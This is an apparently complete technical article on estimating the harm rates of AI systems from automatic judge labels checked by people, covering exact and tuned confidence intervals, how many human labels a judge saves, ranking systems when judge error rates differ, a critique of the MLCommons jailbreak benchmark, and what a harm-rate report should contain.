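The ±1.0 in the table relies on a normal approximation, which assumes the estimate follows a symmetrical bell curve. That is reasonable for the flagged group, where people found 120 harmful responses, but not for the unflagged group, where they found one.

If the judge missed 485 harmful responses, 37% of such samples would contain none of them. For those samples, the estimate would be 1.8%, and the standard error formula would set the harm rate among unflagged responses to zero. The interval would run from 1.6% to 2.0%, which excludes the true rate of 2.3%. The stated 95% interval would therefore contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

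An exact interval avoids the approximation by using binomial probabilities directly. The upper limit is the harm rate at which a sample of 200 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing at most one harmful response. The lower limit is the rate at which the sample would have only a 2.5% chance of containing at least one. For one harmful response in 200, these limits are 0.01% and 2.75%, so the judge could have missed between 12 and 2,670 harmful responses among the 97,000 it left unflagged.

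Adding the 1,800 harmful responses estimated among the flagged ones puts the upper end near 4.5%. To include the uncertainty in the flagged group, the team can square the distance from each group's estimate to its limit, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a full interval of about 1.8% to 4.5%. The interval extends much further above the estimate of 2.3% than below it because the flagged group alone shows that at least about 1.6% of responses are harmful, while the number of harmful responses the judge missed is unknown.

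Chen, Lu and colleagues use a common adjustment, which calculates the interval on the scale of log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and converts it back. This keeps the limits between 0% and 100% and makes the interval asymmetric in the right direction. In the example it gives 1.5% to 3.5%. The upper limit is still a full percentage point below the exact one, because the adjustment starts from the same standard error. More complicated methods have this problem too. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to choose which items people label, reports that its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have on a dataset of rare events.

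The main way to reduce the uncertainty is to have people check more unflagged responses. If they checked another 200 and found one more harmful response, the estimate would stay at 2.3%, but its upper limit would fall from 4.5% to about 3.6%.

### What tuning costs in a small sample

*PPI++* describes intervals that "always improve" on those from human labels alone, but this holds only when the human-checked sample is large, because a team has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated exactly how much estimating λ this way worsens the results, assuming unlimited judge labels.

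Their simplest result is for Gaussian data, where human and judge scores both follow bell curves. Tuning beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the two is stronger than

1/√(*n* − 2).

With 20 human labels the correlation must exceed 0.24, and with 400 it must exceed 0.05. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the human labels, tuning always makes the estimate worse, since the estimated λ is never exactly zero.

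The threshold is higher for a version called cross-fitting. The team splits the human labels in half, estimates λ on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Cross-fitting keeps the estimate unbiased for any kind of data, but each λ comes from only half of the labels, so the correlation must exceed 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), which is 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 400.

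The judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.68, well above all of these thresholds. But rare yes-or-no labels are far from normally distributed, and tuning λ adds more error with them. For the running example, Mani and colleagues' formula for any distribution gives a cross-fitted margin of 1.25 points, hardly better than the basic method's 1.3. If the team knew the best λ, the margin would be 1.1.

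Estimating λ and the harm rate on the same labels has a different drawback, which is that it can bias the estimated harm rate. By their formula, estimates in the running example would be about 0.14 percentage points too low on average. This happens when λ combines a covariance from the 400 checks with the judge's variance over all responses. Calculating the harmful share separately for the checked responses that the judge flagged and those it didn't, as in the 2.4% example, avoids nearly all of the bias.

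The usual standard error also treats the estimated λ as known. As a result, the tuned interval looks narrower than the human-only interval even when the tuned estimate is worse. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labels, the tuned intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Even with perfect tuning, the savings have a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can save at most half of the human labels, however many labels the judge provides. The theorem has these conditions:

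- Human and judge labels are both yes-or-no.
- The human-checked items are a simple random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels, not the content of the items.
- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the tested model gives a good answer.

Under these conditions the squared correlation is at most 0.5, so each human label is worth at most two.

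In a safety benchmark, a good answer is a safe one. A judge that never flags anything agrees with people on exactly the safe responses, so the last condition means that the judge being evaluated is no more accurate overall than one that never flags. As the first section explained, this is true whenever no more than half of the judge's flags are right. The theorem therefore covers many judges that are good at finding harm, provided harm is rare enough that false alarms outnumber correct flags.

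That limit narrowly fails to apply to the judge in the running example, because the judge agrees with people on 98.3% of responses and the tested system is safe on 97.7%. Dorner and colleagues also prove a looser limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, each human label is worth at most 2/ε labels used without the judge. Here the judge makes 1,685 mistakes and the system gives 2,285 harmful responses, so ε is 0.74 and the limit is 2.7, compared with an actual figure of 1.9.

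The gains in their experiments mostly fell short of the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with leading 2024 models as judges, each human label was worth less than two labels used alone, and often much less, except when the judges assessed the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but each human label was still worth less than two when the judge was weaker than the model it assessed.

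High agreement does not guarantee that a judge will save any human labels. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful and the judge flags 1% of all responses at random. It agrees with people on 98% of responses and flags the right proportion, but its labels have zero correlation with theirs, so it saves no human labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, recommend choosing automatic measures by their squared correlation with human labels, which is roughly the share of human labels saved. They point out that a measure that reliably runs opposite to human judgement saves as much as one that agrees with it.

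For a judge with fixed error rates, the squared correlation is

*h*(1 − *h*) × (sensitivity − false positive rate)² / (*F*(1 − *F*)),

where *h* is the harm rate and *F* the flagged rate. It falls quickly as harm becomes rarer. With the running example's judge, which has a sensitivity of 79% and a false positive rate of 1.2%, the savings would be:

| Harm rate | Judge's precision | Share of random human checks saved |
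|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 66% |
| 2.3% | 60% | 46% |
| 1% | 39% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 5% |

The limit of one half assumes a simple random sample, so it does not apply when flagged and unflagged responses are sampled separately. In the running example, splitting the checks evenly between the two groups made each one worth 2.3 random checks, and the best split made each worth 3.2. Dorner and colleagues mention that a judge can also save more than half of the human checks if judging is much easier than the task itself, or if the team has enough data to train a specialised judge.

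### Planning the number of checks

A team can use the same correlation to decide how many checks to buy. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give formulas for the number of human labels needed to detect a difference of a given size. With far more judge labels than human ones, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ from a fixed value, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

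*n* = (1 − squared correlation) × *h*(1 − *h*) × (2.8/Δ)².

To show that a system with a 2.3% harm rate differs from a target one percentage point away, the team would need about 1,750 human checks using human labels alone, or about 940 using the tuned method. To plan for a confidence interval instead, the team replaces 2.8 with 1.96 and Δ with the margin it wants. The last column below uses the best split between flagged and unflagged responses.

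| 95% margin wanted | Human labels alone | Tuned method, random checks | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.0 points | 860 | 460 | 270 |
| ±0.5 points | 3,430 | 1,850 | 1,060 |

The inputs are the expected harm rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the team can guess from earlier work or estimate from a small pilot. The result depends on these values, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with a higher harm rate and a less accurate judge.

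An automatic judge that seems good can save very few human labels. One of the case studies by Chen, Guo and Li estimates how many skin images show melanoma, a cancer found in 1.8% of them. Without a model, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes 1,334 confirmed diagnoses. The best of three models, which analysed the images themselves, reduced this only to 1,296, even though it gave a random melanoma a higher score than a random harmless image 83% of the time. The squared correlation between its scores and the diagnoses was below 0.05. In another case study, where two types of cell were about equally common and the squared correlation was 0.98, the number of labels needed fell from 785 to 306.

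These formulas also rely on the normal approximation. In simulations with a very accurate judge and only 20 human labels, they overstated the chance of detecting a difference by about 10%. The outcome in those simulations occurred 30% of the time, so the error could be larger for rarer harms. The 270 checks in the table would include about 220 unflagged responses and probably only one missed harm, which would again make the normal interval far too optimistic. The 1,060 checks would include about four missed harms. A plan should state how many missed harms people can expect to find. If that number is below about five, the plan should use the exact interval.

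### Choosing a method

If the judge has already labelled the benchmark and nobody has started checking, it is usually best to have people check separate random samples of flagged and unflagged responses. The team weights each group's harmful rate by the group's size and uses an exact interval for any group with only a few harmful responses. The calculation needs no λ, and the checks also measure the judge's precision.

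If people have already labelled a simple random sample, the team can use the tuned method by applying the same weights. The sample must contain enough flagged responses to estimate what share of them are harmful. A sample of 400 contains about 12 flagged responses, which is barely enough, and a sample of 50 may contain none.

A team that cannot get human labels for the system it is testing, but has measured the judge's error rates elsewhere, can use the Rogan-Gladen correction. This assumes that those rates also hold for the system being tested, and prediction-powered inference would need the same assumption. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* proves that when the human labels come from a different system, prediction-powered inference is unbiased only if λ equals 1/(sensitivity − false positive rate), which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

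As the judge gets closer to guessing, the best λ in the tuned method approaches zero and the estimate depends more and more on the human labels, while the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by a number close to zero. In one test in that paper, the two judges that marked Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions were only 9 and 18 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. The Rogan-Gladen intervals for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%, and the tuned method gave the most accurate estimates overall.

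Human labels alone are the better choice when there are only a few dozen of them, when the judge's correlation with people is weak or unknown, or when the team used the same labels to write the judge's instructions. A plain count with an exact interval needs no assumptions about the judge, and the tuned method would improve the estimate only slightly in these cases. The team should choose a method before it sees the results, because picking whichever gives the lowest rate or the narrowest interval would make the system look safer, or the result more certain, than it is.

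A judge that is too weak to adjust an estimate can still help people choose which responses to check. At a harm rate of 0.1%, adjusting the estimate with the running example's judge would save only 5% of random checks, but by the same variance formulas, dividing the checks optimally between flagged and unflagged responses would save about two thirds. That saving is possible only when people check many responses, because only about one in 4,600 unflagged responses would be harmful, and a few hundred checks of them would probably find no harm.

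## Comparing and ranking models when the labels are imperfect

Often a team only needs to know which of two systems is safer, or whether a change made one system worse. When the same automatic judge labels both systems' responses, its errors cancel out only if it errs at the same rates on both. A common defence of automatic labels assumes that the errors cancel, but a human-checked sample that pools the two systems' responses cannot show whether the error rates match.

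### When a shared judge's errors cancel

If the sensitivity and false positive rate are the same for systems A and B, subtracting one flagged rate from the other gives

difference in flagged rates = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × difference in harm rates.

Suppose 5% of model A's responses and 4% of model B's are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 5.45% of A's responses and 4.56% of B's. The measured difference is 0.89 percentage points instead of 1, but it has the right sign, as it will for any judge that flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones.

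A smaller difference is harder to tell from chance. Distinguishing harm rates of 5% and 10% with the running example's judge (79% sensitivity, 1.2% false positives) takes about 1.6 times as many responses as it would with perfect labels. With the judge error rates MLCommons published for its jailbreak benchmark (83.6% sensitivity, 37.9% false positives), it takes about 17 times as many.

### When error rates differ between systems

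Now suppose the false positive rate is 1% for A but 4% for B, perhaps because B's refusals include long explanations that mention the dangerous topic.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 5% | 4% |
| Harmful and flagged | 4.50% | 3.60% |
| Harmless but flagged | 0.95% | 3.84% |
| Flagged rate | 5.45% | 7.44% |

A now looks safer than B, although it is harmful more often. The order flips once the judge's false positive rate is more than about 0.9 percentage points higher on B than on A. Missed harm alone would flip the order only if the judge's sensitivity on A fell from 90% to about 72%.

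Much larger differences occur in practice. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used GPT-5-mini to label text from nine models as hate speech, not hate speech or a refusal, then had people label 100 random outputs from each model. The judge disagreed with people on 12.4% of these outputs overall, but on 36% of those from OPT, an older Meta model, 22% from Dolly, 17% from GPT-4 and none from GPT-5-nano or gpt-oss-20b. Most of the errors on OPT were harmless text labelled as hate speech, while all 17 on GPT-4 were refusals labelled as not hate speech, which would not affect its rate of hate speech.

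A judge that raises too many false alarms can overstate a safety method's improvement if the method reduces those false alarms. Some papers argue that such a judge can only understate an improvement. *SARSteer*, whose judge made far more false alarms than misses, concludes that its method probably works better than the measured results suggest. If the judge's error rates were the same with and without the method, this would be right, and the measured improvement would be about 85% of the true one. But the published counts pool responses from both conditions, so they can't show whether the rates were the same. The judge often raised false alarms on safe responses about dangerous topics. If the method turns such responses into plain refusals, the judge will raise fewer false alarms, and part of the measured improvement will come from that. The annotators did not know which model or condition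 each response came from, so splitting their labels by condition would fairly test whether the error rates differ.

*Remembering More, Risking More* published its counts by condition. The judge raised more false alarms on agents with memory than on agents without it, and these extra false alarms nearly doubled the apparent harm from adding memory.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) describes 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at random, at rates based on observed disagreement. The model rankings stayed very similar, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. But random flips affect all models in much the same way, so a ranking should survive them. *XL-SafetyBench* acknowledges that the test does not rule out systematic bias.

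### How a correction can make a comparison worse

To save labels, a team might measure the judge's error rates on one system and use them to correct both. The false positive rate then drops out of the comparison, and the corrected difference is the measured difference divided by (sensitivity − false positive rate). Dividing by a positive number less than one cannot reverse a wrong order and makes the gap larger. In the example, applying A's error rates to both systems gives the correct 5.0% for A but 7.2% for B, whose true rate is 4%. The error in B's corrected rate is

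(*h* × difference in sensitivity + (1 − *h*) × difference in false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate),

where *h* is B's harm rate, the differences are B's values minus A's, and the denominator uses A's error rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows this with real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Two judges then decided, without seeing the final answers, whether each model's reasoning was right. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The last two columns use the same number of reference labels. The second-to-last column takes all of them from Qwen's answers and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to both models. The last column splits them between the models and uses the tuned method (PPI++).

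| Subject and judge | True difference | Judge labels alone | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | Tuned method, labels from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
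| Law, Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |

In biology, both judges put the weaker model ahead, and correcting with Qwen's error rates widened that false lead. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. For biology and maths, every 95% interval in the middle two columns of estimates lay entirely below zero, so a reader could not have told from them that the sign was wrong. The tuned method got the sign right in biology but made the difference about three times too large.

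The law results show that a comparison can be accurate by luck. Mistral Large overstated the accuracy of both models by about 39 points, so the errors cancelled almost exactly. The other judge's errors did not cancel, and its labels put the models in the wrong order.

Errors matter more when comparing two systems than when estimating one system's rate, because the difference between the two rates is usually much smaller than either rate and is affected by the errors in both. A three-point error matters little if a system's accuracy is 75%, but it can reverse a two-point lead.

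The paper recommends measuring sensitivity minus false positive rate separately for each system, and distrusting a shared correction if the results differ clearly. Passing this check is not enough, because in maths the results did not differ clearly and the shared correction still gave a false lead. When harm is rare, a difference in false positive rates is the most damaging kind, and the check can miss it. If the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate are both three points higher on B than on A, sensitivity minus false positive rate is the same for both systems, but B's flagged rate is three points higher than it would be with A's error rates. A safety team should therefore compare the false positive rates themselves.

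### A conclusion that survived human labels

Some conclusions do not depend on small differences between error rates. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards for the chatbot Vicuna-7B. Using several safeguards together helps most if they fail on different requests, so the researchers measured how strongly each pair's failures were correlated. For comparison, they ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard and found a correlation of 0.62 between runs. No pair's correlation was clearly higher, so they had no evidence that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond what the attack itself produced.

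One of the researchers then labelled the responses from 584 of the 2,400 attempts, without seeing the judge's verdict or which safeguard was in use. For most of these responses, the judge had given inconsistent verdicts or declined to give one. Substituting the human labels changed 213 verdicts and raised attack success rates by up to six points. The yardstick fell to 0.59, and the main conclusion held.

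This evidence is reassuring but limited. Three quarters of the labels were still the judge's, and in a sample of 80 verdicts on which the judge had been consistent, the researcher disagreed with 17. A finding of no clear difference is also easier to preserve than a ranking.

The size of the study's largest effect is another reason to trust it despite imperfect labels. One safeguard, a separate model that screens prompts and responses, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. That order would reverse only if the judge were wrong about more than a third of the responses in at least one condition. Another safeguard cut the rate only to 65%, and that nine-point gap is much less secure because relabelling can move a rate by six points.

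### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

A benchmark from the consortium behind AILuminate relies on the idea that errors cancel. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. They sent each request in plain form and again after rewriting it with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a system's safeguards. A group of models judged the responses and flagged 11.08% of those to the plain requests and 18.65% of those to the jailbreaks. The difference between these rates, 7.57 percentage points, is the Resilience Gap.

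To test the judge, MLCommons collected human labels for 859 responses, which came from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 systems. Nine people rated 40 of the responses and one person rated the other 819. The nine agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, but less well on the two scores that determine it. Reliability was 0.54 for whether a response treats the harm as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gives practical help. MLCommons added two attacks after finalizing this set, so at least one of the 11 attacks in the published results has no human labels.

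Against these labels, the judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. Maple and colleagues state that the second figure is a share of the harmless responses, so it is a false positive rate. But it cannot be the false positive rate on the benchmark's own responses. With these error rates, the judge would flag 37.9% of responses from a system that was never harmful, and more from any other system. It flagged only 11.08% of responses to the plain requests and 18.65% of responses to the jailbreaks, and only 35.7% for the most effective category of attack. Adjusting for the judge's error rates with the Rogan-Gladen correction gives impossible harm rates of −59% for the plain requests and −42% for the jailbreaks.

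If the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, its false positive rate must be below the share of all responses it flags. That rate is therefore at most about 11% on the plain requests and 19% on the jailbreaks. On plain requests about violent crime, it is at most 1.56%. An earlier version of the benchmark has the same problem. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) reported a false positive rate of 29.7%, but their judge flagged only about 20% of responses to plain requests.

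The most likely explanation is that the human-labelled responses were harder to judge than those in the benchmark, many of which may be simple refusals. MLCommons also used the same 859 labels to choose the judge, but this would tend to make the judge's measured error rates too low rather than too high. Whatever the cause, neither the published error rates nor any other figures describe the judge's performance on the eight systems.

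The judge also influenced which requests the benchmark contains. MLCommons ran about 12,000 candidate requests through 12 systems and kept those for which the judge flagged at least two responses. Among these, it favoured requests with the most responses judged safe, and two reviewers then made the final choice. This process may favour requests for which the judge tends to flag safe responses by mistake, since two mistaken flags were enough to keep a request as a candidate.

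A change in the judge's false positive rate could produce the whole Resilience Gap. If 5% of responses were harmful both with and without jailbreaks, and the judge caught 83.6% of them, a rise in its false positive rate from 7.3% to 15.2% would reproduce the published flagged rates. Such a rise is plausible because jailbreaks often produce encoded or fictional responses that are hard to judge.

The contrast between large and small systems is harder to explain by judge error. The average gap was about 21 points for the three smaller systems and close to zero for the five larger ones. The judge's errors would have to differ greatly between the two groups, which is a stronger assumption, though possible given the HateBench results. Three of the larger systems had fewer flagged responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list judge error among the possible reasons and call for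 further investigation. They also withhold each system's results by hazard until they can give margins of error that include the judge's mistakes.

### Grades relative to a reference system

MLCommons divides each system's flagged rate by that of a reference system, a small open-weight one with good baseline results. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". Only the top grade, "Excellent", uses an absolute limit, which requires a flagged rate of at most 0.1%.

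The developers have defended relative grades since the first AILuminate benchmark. Ghosh and colleagues explained that their judge probably flags too many responses, but that the reference system's score has the same bias, which greatly reduces the effect on grades. They also wanted grades to reflect what widely available systems can achieve, so that the standard rises as those systems improve. Goel and colleagues argued that even an inaccurate judge can support meaningful grades if its signal is consistent. Maple and colleagues claimed more cautiously that comparing systems with the reference offsets errors common to all systems, but not errors that vary with response length or format.

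Even false alarms common to all systems distort the ratio of two flagged rates. They add a similar amount to both rates, which cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other but pulls their ratio towards 1. In this table, the reference system has a harm rate of 5% and the judge has a sensitivity of 83.6% on every system.

| System's harm rate | True ratio and grade | With 10% false positives | With 37.9% false positives |
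|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2, Very Good | 0.78, Good | 0.95, Good |
| 10% | 2.0, Fair | 1.27, Good | 1.06, Good |
| 20% | 4.0, Poor | 1.81, Fair | 1.17, Good |

The order of the systems is right in every column, but most of the grades are wrong. In the last column, a system that was always harmful would have a ratio of only 2.1 and one that was never harmful would have 0.94, so no system could receive "Poor" or "Very Good". Shared errors therefore make bad systems look better and good ones look worse.

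The best choice of judge depends on whether the benchmark compares systems by the difference between their harm rates or by the ratio. Goel and colleagues compared five candidates and chose one with a sensitivity of 82.9% and a false positive rate of 29.7%. It had the largest gap between the two rates, so it would preserve differences best. Another candidate, with a sensitivity of 61.4% and a false positive rate of 12.9%, would have distorted ratios less. If the reference system had a harm rate of 5% and another system had four times that rate, this candidate would have given a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 4, and the chosen judge about 1.2.

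The 264 plain requests are too few to test the 0.1% limit for "Excellent". A single flag is already 0.38%, so a system can earn the grade only if the judge flags nothing. By the rule of three, zero flags are compatible with a true flagged rate of up to 1.1%, 11 times the limit. A system with a true flagged rate of 0.5% would earn "Excellent" about 27% of the time, and one at the 0.1% limit would miss it 23% of the time. The limit comes from AILuminate, whose official test has about 12,000 prompts, enough to allow 12 flags.

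False alarms also make the grade hard for safe systems to earn. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, a system that was never harmful would have only a 7% chance of "Excellent". For a 95% chance, the judge would have to wrongly flag only about 0.02%. Feng and colleagues' test avoids this problem by converting the limit on the rate of harmful responses into a limit on the rate of flagged responses. With the published error rates, a 0.1% limit on harmful responses becomes a 37.95% limit on flagged ones, which again shows that those error rates cannot apply here.

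### Pairing and clustering by prompt

Two systems usually answer the same prompts, and some prompts draw harmful responses far more often than others. An analysis that compares the systems prompt by prompt removes much of this variation. If *b* is the share of prompts on which only A is harmful and *c* the share on which only B is, the difference in harm rates is *b* − *c*, with a standard error of

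√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*).

Prompts on which both systems respond harmfully, or neither does, don't affect the difference between their rates of harmful responses. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 300 pairs of attack attempts, with and without the safeguard, which cut the attack success rate from 74% to 65%. The attack succeeded only without the safeguard in 43 pairs, and only with it in 15. The margin of error for the difference is 4.9 points when the attempts are analyzed as pairs, and would be 7.3 points if the two sets were treated as unrelated.

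Pairing does not correct the judge's errors. If the judge raises more false alarms on one system than on the other, pairing narrows the interval around a wrong estimate of the difference.

Several responses to one prompt also carry less information than the same number of responses to different prompts. Survey statisticians adjust for this with a version of the formula for effective votes:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

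where *m* is the number of responses per prompt and *r* is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the 300 attempts were three runs on each of 100 harmful requests. The correlation between runs was 0.62 with no safeguard, so those 300 attempts were worth about 300 / (1 + 2 × 0.62), or 134 independent ones. Their published interval for the attack success rate, 69% to 79%, matches 300 independent attempts. With 134 it would be about 67% to 81%. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about harmful requests in general, though not for a claim about those 100 requests alone.

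The MLCommons benchmark has about 2,900 jailbreak responses per system if each of the 11 attacks covers all 264 requests. If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between responses to the same request, they provide as much information as about 730 independent responses. Adding more attacks on the same requests could never raise this equivalent number above 264 / 0.3, or 880, but adding new requests could.

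The same formula applies to labels used to check a judge. The 859 human labels cover only 15 requests, with about 57 responses to each. If the judge's errors on the same request have a correlation of 0.1, the labels give about as much information as 130 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, that falls to about 48. The 15 requests also average fewer than two per hazard category, so one unusual request could largely determine the judge's measured accuracy for a whole category.

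The bootstrap is a simple way to allow for both pairing and clustering. A computer draws prompts at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. For each prompt drawn, it includes every response from both systems. It then recalculates the difference between the systems, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

### Spreading human checks across systems

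Human checks should cover every system in the comparison. In the MMLU-Pro results, splitting a fixed number of labels between the two models worked much better than using them all on one. Maple and colleagues plan to collect human labels for more systems in their next version, because the labels varied more between systems than between annotators. Some of that variation may arise because some systems are more harmful, so studies should also test whether the judge's errors vary between systems.

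Checking some of each system's flagged responses is a first step that takes little work. In the example where A and B are ranked in the wrong order, 83% of A's flags are right but only 48% of B's. Checking 50 flags from each would probably reveal this difference. Multiplying each system's flagged rate by the share of its flags that are right gives 4.5% for A and 3.6% for B, which puts them in the correct order. With 50 checks per system, the margin on that 0.9-point difference is about 1.2 points, so the order would still be uncertain. With 200 checks per system, the margin falls to about 0.6 points.

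A full comparison also needs checks of unflagged responses, and its precision falls quickly as the same number of checks is divided among more systems. In the running example, the best split of 400 checks between flagged and unflagged responses gave a margin of 0.8 points for one system. If two similar systems get 200 checks each, the margin on their difference is about 1.6 points. With eight systems and 50 checks each, the margin for any pair is at least 3.2 points, and the normal approximation behind that figure is unreliable with so few checks. A team with a small budget should therefore concentrate its checks on the systems that its decision depends on, such as two candidates for release.

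An even split of checks is also inefficient when every system is compared with the same reference, as in the MLCommons grades, because an error in the reference's rate affects every grade. The same problem arises in clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group. A standard rule is to give the control group √*k* times as many patients as each treatment group, where *k* is the number of treatments. With seven systems and one reference, this rule would assign about 110 of 400 checks to the reference and about 41 to each system.

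The same annotators should label responses from all the systems, with the responses mixed together and the system names hidden. If each annotator labels a different system, a strict annotator will make one system look more harmful. The checks should also cover as many prompts as possible. For two systems, A and B, with 200 checks each, labelling both systems' responses to the same 200 prompts keeps the benefits of pairing and avoids clustering. If the team samples flagged and unflagged responses separately, it can group prompts by whether the judge flagged both responses, only A's, only B's or neither. It can then draw prompts from each group and weight the results by group size.

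## Reporting a harm rate and its uncertainty

The running example gives two correct numbers for the same system, a flagged rate of 3.0% and an estimated harm rate of 2.3%. A team could publish either, but readers would draw different conclusions from each.

### A poor statement and a good one

A poor report of the result might read:

> The system's harm rate is 3.0% (95% interval 2.9% to 3.1%). Our judge agrees with human labels on 98% of responses.

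The arithmetic is right, but the 3.0% and its interval describe the flagged rate, and a judge that never flagged anything would also agree with people on about 98% of these responses. A good report takes a few more lines:

> The judge flagged 3,000 of 100,000 responses (3.0%). Reviewers who could not see its verdicts labelled random samples of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses, using version 2 of our standard. They found that 120 of the flagged responses and 1 of the unflagged responses were harmful. After weighting by group size, we estimate that 2.3% of all the responses are harmful (95% interval 1.8% to 4.5%). The upper limit is high because our estimate of what the judge missed depends on the single harmful response found in the unflagged sample. The rate applies to this set of prompts, not to ordinary use.

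A reader who prefers another method can recalculate the estimate from the counts in this version.

### What the report should contain

| What to report | How it can change the conclusion |
|---|---|
| The written standard and its version | Strict and lenient labels differ on about 10% of the agent records in ASSEBench |
| The population and the unit | One harmful reply in a conversation of fifty is 2% by response and 100% by conversation |
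| Who labelled what, and what they could see | On one Pinterest policy, a single reviewer's false positive rate was 1.9 points higher than that of a majority of three |
| How many items people checked, how the team chose them, and how many were harmful in each group | Without weights, the judge's sensitivity in the running example would appear to be 99% instead of 79% |
| The judge's model, version and exact instructions | Asking GPT-5.2 one question instead of two raised its flagged rate on TikTok comments from 21.8% to 30.2% |
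| Both error rates, with intervals | The false positive rate of 1.2% is fairly certain (1.0% to 1.4%), but the sensitivity of 79% could be anywhere from about 40% to 99% |
| The flagged rate beside the corrected rate | Readers can see how large the correction is, and redo it if better error rates appear |
| The method of estimation | One sample of 400 checks gave 3.0%, 2.4% or 2.0%, depending on the method |
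| Results for groups too small to correct | A hazard category with 33 checks and no harmful responses could still have a harm rate of 9% |

Error rates measured on the whole benchmark may not apply to small groups within it. Suppose the judge flagged 40 of the 8,000 responses in one category, or 0.5%. Correcting this with the overall false positive rate of 1.2% gives an impossible harm rate of −0.9%, so the judge must have a lower false positive rate in this category than elsewhere. The team should publish the 40 flags and the number of human checks, and label the 0.5% as uncorrected.

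Official guidance covers part of this list. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), calls for evaluators to publish the judge's version and prompt, the instructions given to human raters, and how far people audited the automatic scores. It recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, but it doesn't call for the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, which readers need to convert a flagged rate into a harm rate. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, recommends validating automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. However, it mainly concerns capability tests and excludes attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results.

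ISED advises against publishing working jailbreaks or questions about building weapons, and suggests describing how the dataset was made instead. A team can follow this advice and still publish its counts and error rates.

### What an ordinary error bar covers

A harm rate is uncertain because of the choice of prompts, variation in the system's answers to the same prompt, the judge's errors, and disagreement among people about what is harmful.

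*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the earlier standard for error bars, deals with prompts and answers. It recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score, and using a larger standard error when questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

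Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger set. With one answer to each of *n* prompts,

variance of the score = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt) / *n*.

The ordinary error bar covers both parts, because the spread of the observed labels already includes them. Reruns reduce only the variance within prompts. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompts draw a harmful answer 40% of the time and the other 950 never do, so the harm rate is 2%. With perfect labels, the 95% margins would be:

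| Answers per prompt | Margin for similar prompts in general | Margin for these 1,000 prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.87 points | ±0.68 points |
| 10 | ±0.58 points | ±0.21 points |
| Unlimited | ±0.54 points | 0 |

Both margins are legitimate, but one is for performance on the fixed set of questions and the other is for performance on similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A report should say which of the two its interval covers, because an error bar based only on reruns is too narrow for any claim about similar prompts.

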